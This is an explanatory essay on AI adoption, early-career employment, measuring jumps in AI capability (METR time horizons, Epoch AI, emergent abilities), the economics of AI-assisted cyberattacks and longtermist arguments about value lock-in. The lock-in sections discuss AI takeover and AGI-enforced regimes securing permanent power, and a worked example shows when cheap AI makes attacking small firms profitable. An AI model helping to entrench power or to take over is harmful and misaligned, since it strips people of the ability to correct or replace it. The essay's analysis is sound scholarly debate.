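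Much of the gap may come from older inequalities. About 70% of people in the richer countries have basic digital skills, compared with 48% in the developing ones. If all AI users have these skills, about 39% of people with those skills use AI in the richer countries and 32% in the developing ones, which is a much smaller gap.

History gives some reason to expect a lower ceiling. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that over two centuries the delay before new technologies reached poor countries shrank, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they used them grew. AI reached most countries almost at once, so intensity of use is more important to watch. In September 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would predict and India 0.27 times as much, a 17-fold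 difference per person. Claude is only one product, however, and people in India may prefer others.

Growth has slowed in some leading countries. Singapore gained 0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026, reaching 64.3%, after gaining 2.5 between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the same data, gives Norway's gain as 0.8 points, down from 2.2. The earlier interval was about one and a half times as long, which explains only part of the slowdown. The slowdown could be the upper half of an S-curve, but it covers a single quarter, and Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services. It plans to include more of them in its next report, which will probably raise China's figure in particular.

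Uneven ability across languages may also have slowed adoption in some countries. On the MMLU test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 9 points, and on a harder version of the test GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within 2 points of each other. The share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft attributes Japan's growth partly to the models' improved Japanese, but new national policies also took effect in the same period.

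### Young workers

Adoption may affect beginners and experienced workers very differently. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers by AI. But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

This 19% relative gap could arise without any fall in these young people's employment. If employment in the exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 123, the gap would be about 19%.

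Other studies find weaker effects. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market was at least part of the cause. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so any decline that began then probably had other causes at first.

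Most employers also report little effect on employment. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw none at their firms. In the Census Bureau's data, only 2% reported job cuts related to AI, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Microsoft points out that the number of software developers employed in the US rose by 8.5% in 2025, to a record of about 2.2 million, even though their work is highly exposed to AI.

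These results can be consistent with a large effect on beginners. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and normally replaces the ten who leave each year with five beginners and five experienced people. If AI lets it hire one fewer beginner, openings for beginners fall by 20%, but the workforce shrinks by only 1%, and a manager might well report no effect.

Anthropic's interviews suggest that this is happening in some companies. Only two of the 58 interviewees said that someone had lost their job because AI eliminated their role, but about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Junior technical positions have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring, and its managers put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently.

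The reverse happened to telephone operators, when newcomers found other work and the women already in the job did worse. If companies depend on experienced people to check AI output but hire too few beginners to replace them, a shortage of reviewers could become a new bottleneck in ten or twenty years, unless AI can do the checking by then.

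## Jumps and changes of pace in AI ability and harm

AI's abilities sometimes seem to improve sharply within a few months. This may be a jump, after which progress continues at its old rate from a higher level, or a change of slope, after which progress is faster. It may also be a measurement artefact, caused by a change in the test rather than in the ability.

Suppose an index of ability normally rises by 1 point a month. If it jumps by 6 points and then rises at its usual rate, it stays 6 points above the old trend. If its rate doubles to 2 points a month instead, it is also 6 points above the old trend after six months, but 24 points above it after two years. Someone who looked only at the six-month mark could not tell which had happened.

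### How often technologies have jumped

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published *Discontinuous progress in history*, which looked for jumps in nearly 40 measures of past technology, such as the span of bridges and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It counted an advance as a jump if it brought at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large jump if it brought more than a century's worth. Ten events were clearly large jumps. The atomic bomb, for example, brought several thousand years' worth of progress in explosive power per unit of weight.

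These counts probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose some measures after people suggested they contained one. But the criterion is very strict for a technology that improves as fast as AI. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by about 400,000. A far smaller jump could catch governments and companies unprepared.

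The leap of late 2024 was much smaller than that. In Epoch AI's data, the best ECI score rose from about 119 in March 2022 to 130 in June 2024, or about 5 points a year. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 142 that December. At the earlier rate, this 12-point gain would have taken about two and a half years. It took six months, so o1 arrived about two years early.

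### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities found only in larger models, such as three-digit addition. As models grew, scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' scores. If a dangerous ability appeared the same way, developers might have no warning.

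Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and its errors on different digits are independent:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
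|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 90% |

The first row rises fairly steadily. The second stays close to zero and then rises sharply, although the model has gained no new skill. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they gave partial credit, the jumps largely disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by scoring them more strictly.

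A model's score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily, and a developer who measures that skill directly may be able to predict the jump. But users often care more about the strict score, which counts an answer only if all of it is correct. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits correct goes to the wrong account, so a model that improves steadily at copying digits can go quite suddenly from useless to useful.

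### Epoch AI's test for a speed-up

Finding a change of slope is harder than it sounds, because a flexible enough curve can always be made to bend where the past data bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judges curves by how well they predict data they have not yet seen. It covers four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which a straight line means exponential growth
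- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each. Three were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a barely noticeable bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out some of the data changed which curve predicted best.

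Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures, and fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so there was both a jump and a change of slope. However, several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so the test cannot determine the present growth rate. The pair of lines also cannot predict when the next break will come, because fitting them requires knowing which models belong to the new kind.

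Results on WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training models for. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

The three measures that sped up rely mostly on programming and mathematics, the checkable tasks on which developers have concentrated their training. If the pace of progress doubled on checkable tasks and stayed the same on all others, an index with 80% checkable tasks would show progress 1.8 times as fast as before, and one with 20% would show it 1.2 times as fast. The result is therefore good evidence of faster progress in programming and mathematics, but weak evidence about work whose quality is hard to judge.

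### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to do each task, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks this did not give a usable time, so an expert's value takes its place. METR then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

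ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an h of 64 minutes and a β of 0.6, the model succeeds at 50% of 64-minute tasks, 65% of 32-minute tasks and 80% of 13-minute tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If everyone in the study had taken twice as long, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

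An error that grew with task length would be more serious. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, who finished them in half the time others would have needed. A reported rise from 30 minutes to 8 hours (four doublings) should then have been a rise from 30 minutes to 16 hours (five doublings), so progress would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

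The same proportional increase in time horizon may also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. Their statistical model predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

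METR's measurements have been weakest for long tasks. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the best models were soon solving many of those too. Lee (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

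*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

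This partly answers Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks were contrived and the sample of people was small and biased. More open-ended tasks make the test more realistic, but they add a new source of error because someone has to decide what counts as a useful design.

### A scale without natural units

Whether AI ability jumped or sped up depends on what counts as an equal step in ability. Ten degrees Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no such scale. A higher score usually means a better model, but nobody knows how much better it is.

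Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. The gain of 7 hours was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with more than nine between GPT-3.5's 30 seconds and Opus 4.5. Lewis finds doublings the more believable measure of progress, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. For example, a mathematics student who takes a hundred times as long as a professor to complete a proof isn't obviously a hundred times worse at mathematics.

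Whether a model looks like a leap can also depend on the measure. Marcus observes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Anthropic's Mythos was far ahead of earlier models on METR's graph but close to the existing trend on the ECI.

Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-up might also be an artefact. Most of METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones are chains of many actions. If a model's success at each action rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single actions rises by 5 points, but its score on chains of 20 rises from 12% to 36%. The same arithmetic made abilities seem to emerge. Steady progress would appear to speed up when models moved on from single actions to chains. The ECI could have a similar flaw, because many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate models more sharply than the old ones, appeared at about the same time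 as reasoning models. The agreement Epoch AI found between measures would then reflect the same mistake in both.

By contrast, Nguyen and Fithian's result implies that correcting for difficulty makes the speed-up larger. The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, mostly in a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, yet each doubling took over six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months, or every five at the bottom of the confidence interval, in a range where longer tasks are harder. This does not refute Lewis, who doubts Nguyen and Fithian's assumption that all tasks separate strong and weak models equally sharply.

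Forecasts of dates avoid part of the problem, because whether a model arrives early doesn't depend on the scale used to measure its ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos was already at least 16 hours in May.

### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

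Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to the pace of AI progress on ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares them with figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's tasks. After an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

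OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for longer tasks, which allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table come from drawing a curve of METR's kind through the two rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
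| Implied length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The result for October agrees with Naam's 16 minutes, but this could be luck because 80% is so far outside the measured rates. The table also supports Naam's claim that the 80% length has grown slowly. It hardly changed while the 50% length doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend.

These trends can differ because some kinds of work are difficult for AI even when the tasks are short. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If a fifth of short tasks are of a kind the agents cannot do, their success rate on short tasks will never exceed 80%, however much they improve at the rest.

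Part of the 33-fold gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take METR's testers 160 minutes, which would shrink the gap to about threefold. Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can reliably do in a workplace. But success on the longest tasks in the table nearly tripled in seven months, so progress in the workplace isn't necessarily slow.

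### A second speed-up and how long it might last

METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considers that share very uncertain.

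Whether this looks like a jump or a change of slope depends on which models are included. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The line looks steeper throughout when Anthropic's unreleased models are added.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The index also consists of easily checked tasks, and the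 earlier period may have been unusually slow.

A string of S-curves can look like one steady trend, as Ge and colleagues showed. In this example, a new technique arrives every four periods and adds 10 points along its own S-curve:

| Period | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First technique | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second technique | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
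| Third technique | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Fourth technique | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 5.2 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 |

The total rises by 5 points every two periods, and you can't tell from it that the first technique was exhausted by period 8. If new techniques started arriving every two periods, the total would rise twice as fast. If no fifth technique arrived, the total would level off at 40, but the slowdown wouldn't be visible until after about period 14.

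*METR time horizons now 10x year* applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning. It predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. Raising that share from 1% to 50% increases spending on reinforcement learning 50-fold, on top of any growth in the total budget, but a developer can do this only once. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown so far, unless AI's help with research is a new S-curve that has replaced the old one.

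Knowing the average rate at which AI ability grows isn't enough to predict when it will increase, because the same average can come from many small improvements or a few large ones. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) compares cases that start with the same average growth rate, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. With very small improvements, the first doubling takes about 4 months. If ability grows only through tenfold breakthroughs, the first breakthrough takes 15 months on average, with a one-in-three chance that it comes within six months and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than two years.

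### When steady ability produces sudden harm

Harm can jump even if ability does not. Karnofsky (2025) warned in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that risks such as automated cyberattacks might be impossible to observe at first and become important soon afterwards. One reason is that criminals attack only when they expect to gain more than they spend.

Suppose an attack on any of 100 large firms earns $1,000 on average, counting failed attempts, and an attack on any of 10,000 small firms earns $50. Each attack costs $100, and AI lowers that cost by 10% a month. For six months, only the large firms are worth attacking. In the seventh month, the cost falls below $50, and the number of firms worth attacking rises from 100 to 10,100. If the small firms' values were instead spread evenly between $10 and $90, that number would rise gradually.

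Attackers can also make use of unreliable AI sooner than most people. A hospital cannot use a system that fails half the time unless it carefully checks the output, but a criminal who tries to break into 1,000 companies and succeeds 1% of the time gets into ten.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 appear to show a jump of this kind. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* describes a warning issued on 24 November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The rise fits a fall in cost better than a leap in ability, because the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all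 of those it had seen.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate rose more than sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The Japanese figures do not by themselves show a jump. If the number of reports had doubled every two months from April, it would also have reached this level by October, so telling a jump from a steep but steady climb requires the counts for June to September. A short period can also be unusual by chance, particularly if people noticed it because its count was high.

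Some of the increase could also come from changes in reporting. If attackers break into one software supplier with 300 customers, the regulator may receive 300 reports of a single attack. Companies that read about AI attacks may also search their systems more carefully and find older break-ins. The regulator could check for both by counting separate attacks and sorting them by the date of the break-in. It could also look at reports of lost laptops and misdirected letters, which AI attackers do not cause. If those reports had risen too, companies would be reporting more.

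But a change in Japanese reporting would not explain the British warning, and on 5 December the FBI also warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure going back to at least October. So attacks have probably risen, though it is uncertain by how much. How much of the rise lasts depends on the defenders. If most of the attacks exploit neglected updates and weak passwords, companies can make themselves more expensive to attack within months. In the example, that would put the small firms out of reach again until the cost of an attack fell further.

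## Whether choices made this century could persist indefinitely

America's portage towns have stayed large for about a century since the river trade ended. Some philosophers argue that choices about AI could have effects for millions of years, or for as long as civilisation lasts. This possibility matters most to longtermists, who believe that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future.

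### The wash-out objection

A common objection is that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long enough periods. A new law may shape the next fifty years, but later events gradually erase its influence. Those who make this objection often treat human extinction as an exception, because an extinct species cannot return. On that view, anyone who wants to help the far future should concentrate on keeping humanity alive.

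Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that we are never justified in believing that anything we do now will noticeably improve the world a billion years from now. An action affects the world that late only if its chain of effects never breaks. If the chain has a 50% chance of surviving each century, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Even if the risk of a break were only 1% per million years, its chance of lasting a billion years would be about 0.004%.

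Harris summarises a paper by David Thorstad that lists three separate difficulties: effects may fade, we may be unable to predict which ones will last, and we may not know about the options that would help.

### Three conditions for a lasting effect

The philosopher William MacAskill answered the objection in August 2025 in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. To escape the objection, an effect has to meet three conditions:

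- it could easily have turned out otherwise
- it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life
- it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be.

MacAskill first questions whether extinction is an exception. If humanity died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and about 50% likely that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50% and independent, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty. Someone with no view on which civilisation would be best would therefore have a quarter as much reason to prevent extinction as they would if it were certain to leave the region empty.

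The same person would have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI would probably go on to build a civilisation. Most people who worry about a takeover think that a human civilisation would be better, so they cannot dismiss every other comparison between possible civilisations as hopeless. Schwitzgebel avoids this inconsistency by doubting that even extinction would make the world worse a billion years from now.

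Many writers call a very persistent effect "lock-in". In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will eventually turn out. Suppose ten ideologies each have a 10% chance of eventually dominating the world. If a war leaves two of them with 49% each, much of the outcome has locked in, although nobody yet knows which will win.

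MacAskill considers this the best definition available but prefers to speak of path dependence, because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. A dictator who could change course but never wants to would have the same effect. Another definition, which *What is lock in* quotes, requires that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. Depending on how we describe the property, this definition could exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

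A further reason to prefer path dependence is that uncertainty can fall simply because people learn something. If historians proved that every society ends up democratic, uncertainty about the future would fall sharply, but no choice would have made the difference. MacAskill's first condition rules out such cases.

### What could stop values from changing

Rulers have often wanted to preserve their system for ever, and all of them have failed. MacAskill's main argument is that new technology could remove the causes of their failure:

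| What has upset past systems | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | Very long lives |
| Children reject their parents' values | Successors with values that someone chose for them |
| People change their minds | The ability to fix one's own beliefs |
| Officials reinterpret or ignore the rules | Institutions enforced by advanced AI |
| Inventions shift the balance of power | Technological maturity, when nothing important is left to discover |
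| Rivals compete for power | One dominant country or ruler |
| Neighbours invade | Weapons that make defence far easier than attack |

Most of these depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. MacAskill expects AGI to speed up research so much that the other technologies would arrive within years or decades. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that such an "intelligence explosion" starts within ten years at over one in three.

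MacAskill describes one mechanism, the AI-enforced institution, in the most detail. A government would write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and put the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers. The government would also store copies of the AGI's weights in several places. Because later AGIs would learn and change, it would periodically reload the original to check that they still followed the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

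Choices could also persist through copied or designed people. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with versions of himself. A later dictator might not need police if citizens were designed to approve of the regime. Designing children could also fix values in place without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who choose their children's values could stop that progress.

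Space settlement might make the first division of territory permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to capture, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way.

Someone would still have to want lock-in. MacAskill argues that people usually will, because power helps them protect whatever they value. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds that an open society can choose lock-in later but cannot then reverse it. If an open society had a 1% chance of lock-in each century, its chance of lock-in within 10,000 years would be 63%. But this argument assumes that lock-in is permanent.

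### From ten years of power to permanent power

MacAskill argues that a government might secure a million years of power in stages, though none could do it in one step. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

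"Very likely" is not enough, however. If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten. To last indefinitely, they must keep reducing the risk, and quickly enough:

| Risk in successive periods | Chance of surviving 10 periods | 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the period's number) | 74% | 59% | 47% |
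| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A regime can last forever only if its risks of falling across all periods add up to a finite number. In the second row the risk approaches zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without limit and the regime eventually falls. In the third row the risks add up to 20%.

MacAskill's periods also double in length. With a constant 10% risk per period, the regime has about a 6% chance of surviving 27 periods, which cover more than a billion years. That is over a thousand times the 0.004% in Schwitzgebel's example, because the risk per year roughly halves with each new period. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the yearly risk keeps falling or levels off.

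Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, assumes that the yearly rate of events that cancel an improvement levels off. His model treats this rate as a constant, r, so an improvement survives for t years with probability e^(−rt). He chose a constant rate partly to avoid favouring longtermism, but he also points out that the threats to humanity that worry people most today were largely unimaginable a century ago.

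The rate r includes both the chance that an improvement is lost and the chance that it would have happened later anyway, since either would end its effect. Suppose a good constitution has a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year, and a country without one has the same chance of adopting it. After 10,000 years, 37% of the expected difference between the two countries would remain if only collapse were possible, but only 14% if adoption were possible too. MacAskill's argument therefore requires bad outcomes to be as durable as good ones.

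### What past persistence can show

MacAskill argues that civilisation could settle into a permanent state even though it has been in constant flux so far, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that flux can end, but the ball stops because of friction, and the argument for permanence depends on whether his mechanisms would have a similar effect on history.

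In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared present society to molten glass, which people can still shape before it sets. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is. One of the book's examples of a malleable time is the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, also known as the Warring States period. Schliesser concludes that the absence of an empire helps keep ideas diverse, and that MacAskill focuses too much on technology and too little on institutions. This is a fair criticism of the book. The later essay discusses political power at length, although it still treats technology as what makes permanence possible.

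Institutions that have lasted for centuries are weak evidence that one could last indefinitely. Suppose we do not know whether a constitution's yearly risk of collapse is one in 1,000 or one in a million. Its chance of surviving 250 years would be 78% in the first case and 99.98% in the second, so its survival multiplies the odds in favor of the lower risk by only about 1.3. But its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 0.005% in the first case and 99% in the second. We are also more likely to notice the institutions that survived than the many that did not.

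Past failures to hold on to power are weak evidence too. Every ruler who lost power was mortal, and none could copy loyal officials or design the next generation. If those limits caused the failures, we can learn little from them about rulers without those limits. History does show that people try to make their choices last. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

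### Faithful copies and changing meanings

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. He points out that firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and that software can also last forever but in practice "consistently rots".

Karnofsky argued that digital systems can correct their own errors by keeping several copies of anything important and restoring whatever has changed. Basic probability supports his argument. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, the chance that a majority are corrupted that year is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%.

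But this protects only the text of a goal or the numbers in a network, not how the goal applies to new situations. Suppose a constitution guarantees rights to "persons", and engineers later create beings its drafters never imagined. A thousand identical copies of the original AGI would all give the same answer about whether these beings are persons, but it might not be the answer the drafters wanted. The original AGI may misjudge the beings if it knows nothing about them, but learning about them may change how it interprets the constitution.

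Schwitzgebel also suspects that a system too rigid to change might fail to cope with unforeseen problems. MacAskill expects that advanced AI will predict most such problems, and that inventions will stop causing upheaval once there is little left to invent. Even then, people could found new religions or fall out with their allies. A regime could try to survive by changing its methods while keeping its goals, but it would have to decide which of its rules were goals and which were methods.

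### Rivals

Competition may be the hardest source of change to remove. Hanson points out that many immortal powers could keep competing, and that even a world government would probably meet rival aliens in about a billion years. One version of the lock-in argument assumes that most of the world's great powers agree to set up a common institution, an assumption Schliesser considers utopian.

Karnofsky accepts that better technology does not obviously end competition, but he gives three ways competition might end. The first country to automate research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space could be much easier to defend than to attack. Only the second of these needs an agreement, so Schliesser's objection does not apply to the other two.

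A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether rival immortal institutions would undergo natural selection. If they did, the result might be persistent but not path-dependent. If competition always favoured the most aggressive societies, whoever led at the start, the galaxy would end up in much the same state whatever people chose this century, and the first condition would fail. Karnofsky had considered a similar future and argued that what happens this century may determine whether such a competition takes place at all, since a dominant power or a treaty could prevent it.

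Preventing one kind of lock-in could cause another. In his book, MacAskill proposes a long period of reflection before humanity takes irreversible steps, with limits on how far any country could dominate the others. Hanson warns that an authority strong enough to enforce those limits could lock in its own values. MacAskill acknowledges in the book that some institutions would have to be locked in to prevent something worse, but Hanson argues that he overlooks how dangerous those institutions might be.

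### Whether anyone can predict what would be better

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. To reduce the variance by a third, events this century would have to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21 in either direction. MacAskill based the estimate on his own judgement, not a formal model.

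Even if the estimate is right, people may be unable to steer the outcome. Suppose one of two countries will dominate the world forever, and one would create a future worth 100 and the other a future worth 0. The variance disappears when one of them wins. But if nobody can tell beforehand which country would create the better future, supporting either is worth 50 on average, and the third condition fails. Someone who could pick the better country 51% of the time would raise the expected value to 51, which longtermists would consider a huge gain if the future is vast.

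Schwitzgebel denies that we can justify even 51% confidence when the outcome is a billion years away, and shows how easy it is to invent a story with numbers attached. Suppose a nuclear war now had a 5% chance of destroying humanity but otherwise frightened the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He argues that we have no good way to tell whether this story is less reliable than the ones longtermists find attractive.

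Some bad outcomes are easier to recognise than others. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to hear a good argument against their views. This is more convincing than a guess about which democracy would govern best in a million years. It is much less clear whether other mechanisms of persistence would be good or bad. Very long lives, for example, could keep tyrants in power, but could also give people time to learn from their mistakes.

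Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits. Many people are unwilling to base decisions on such probabilities.

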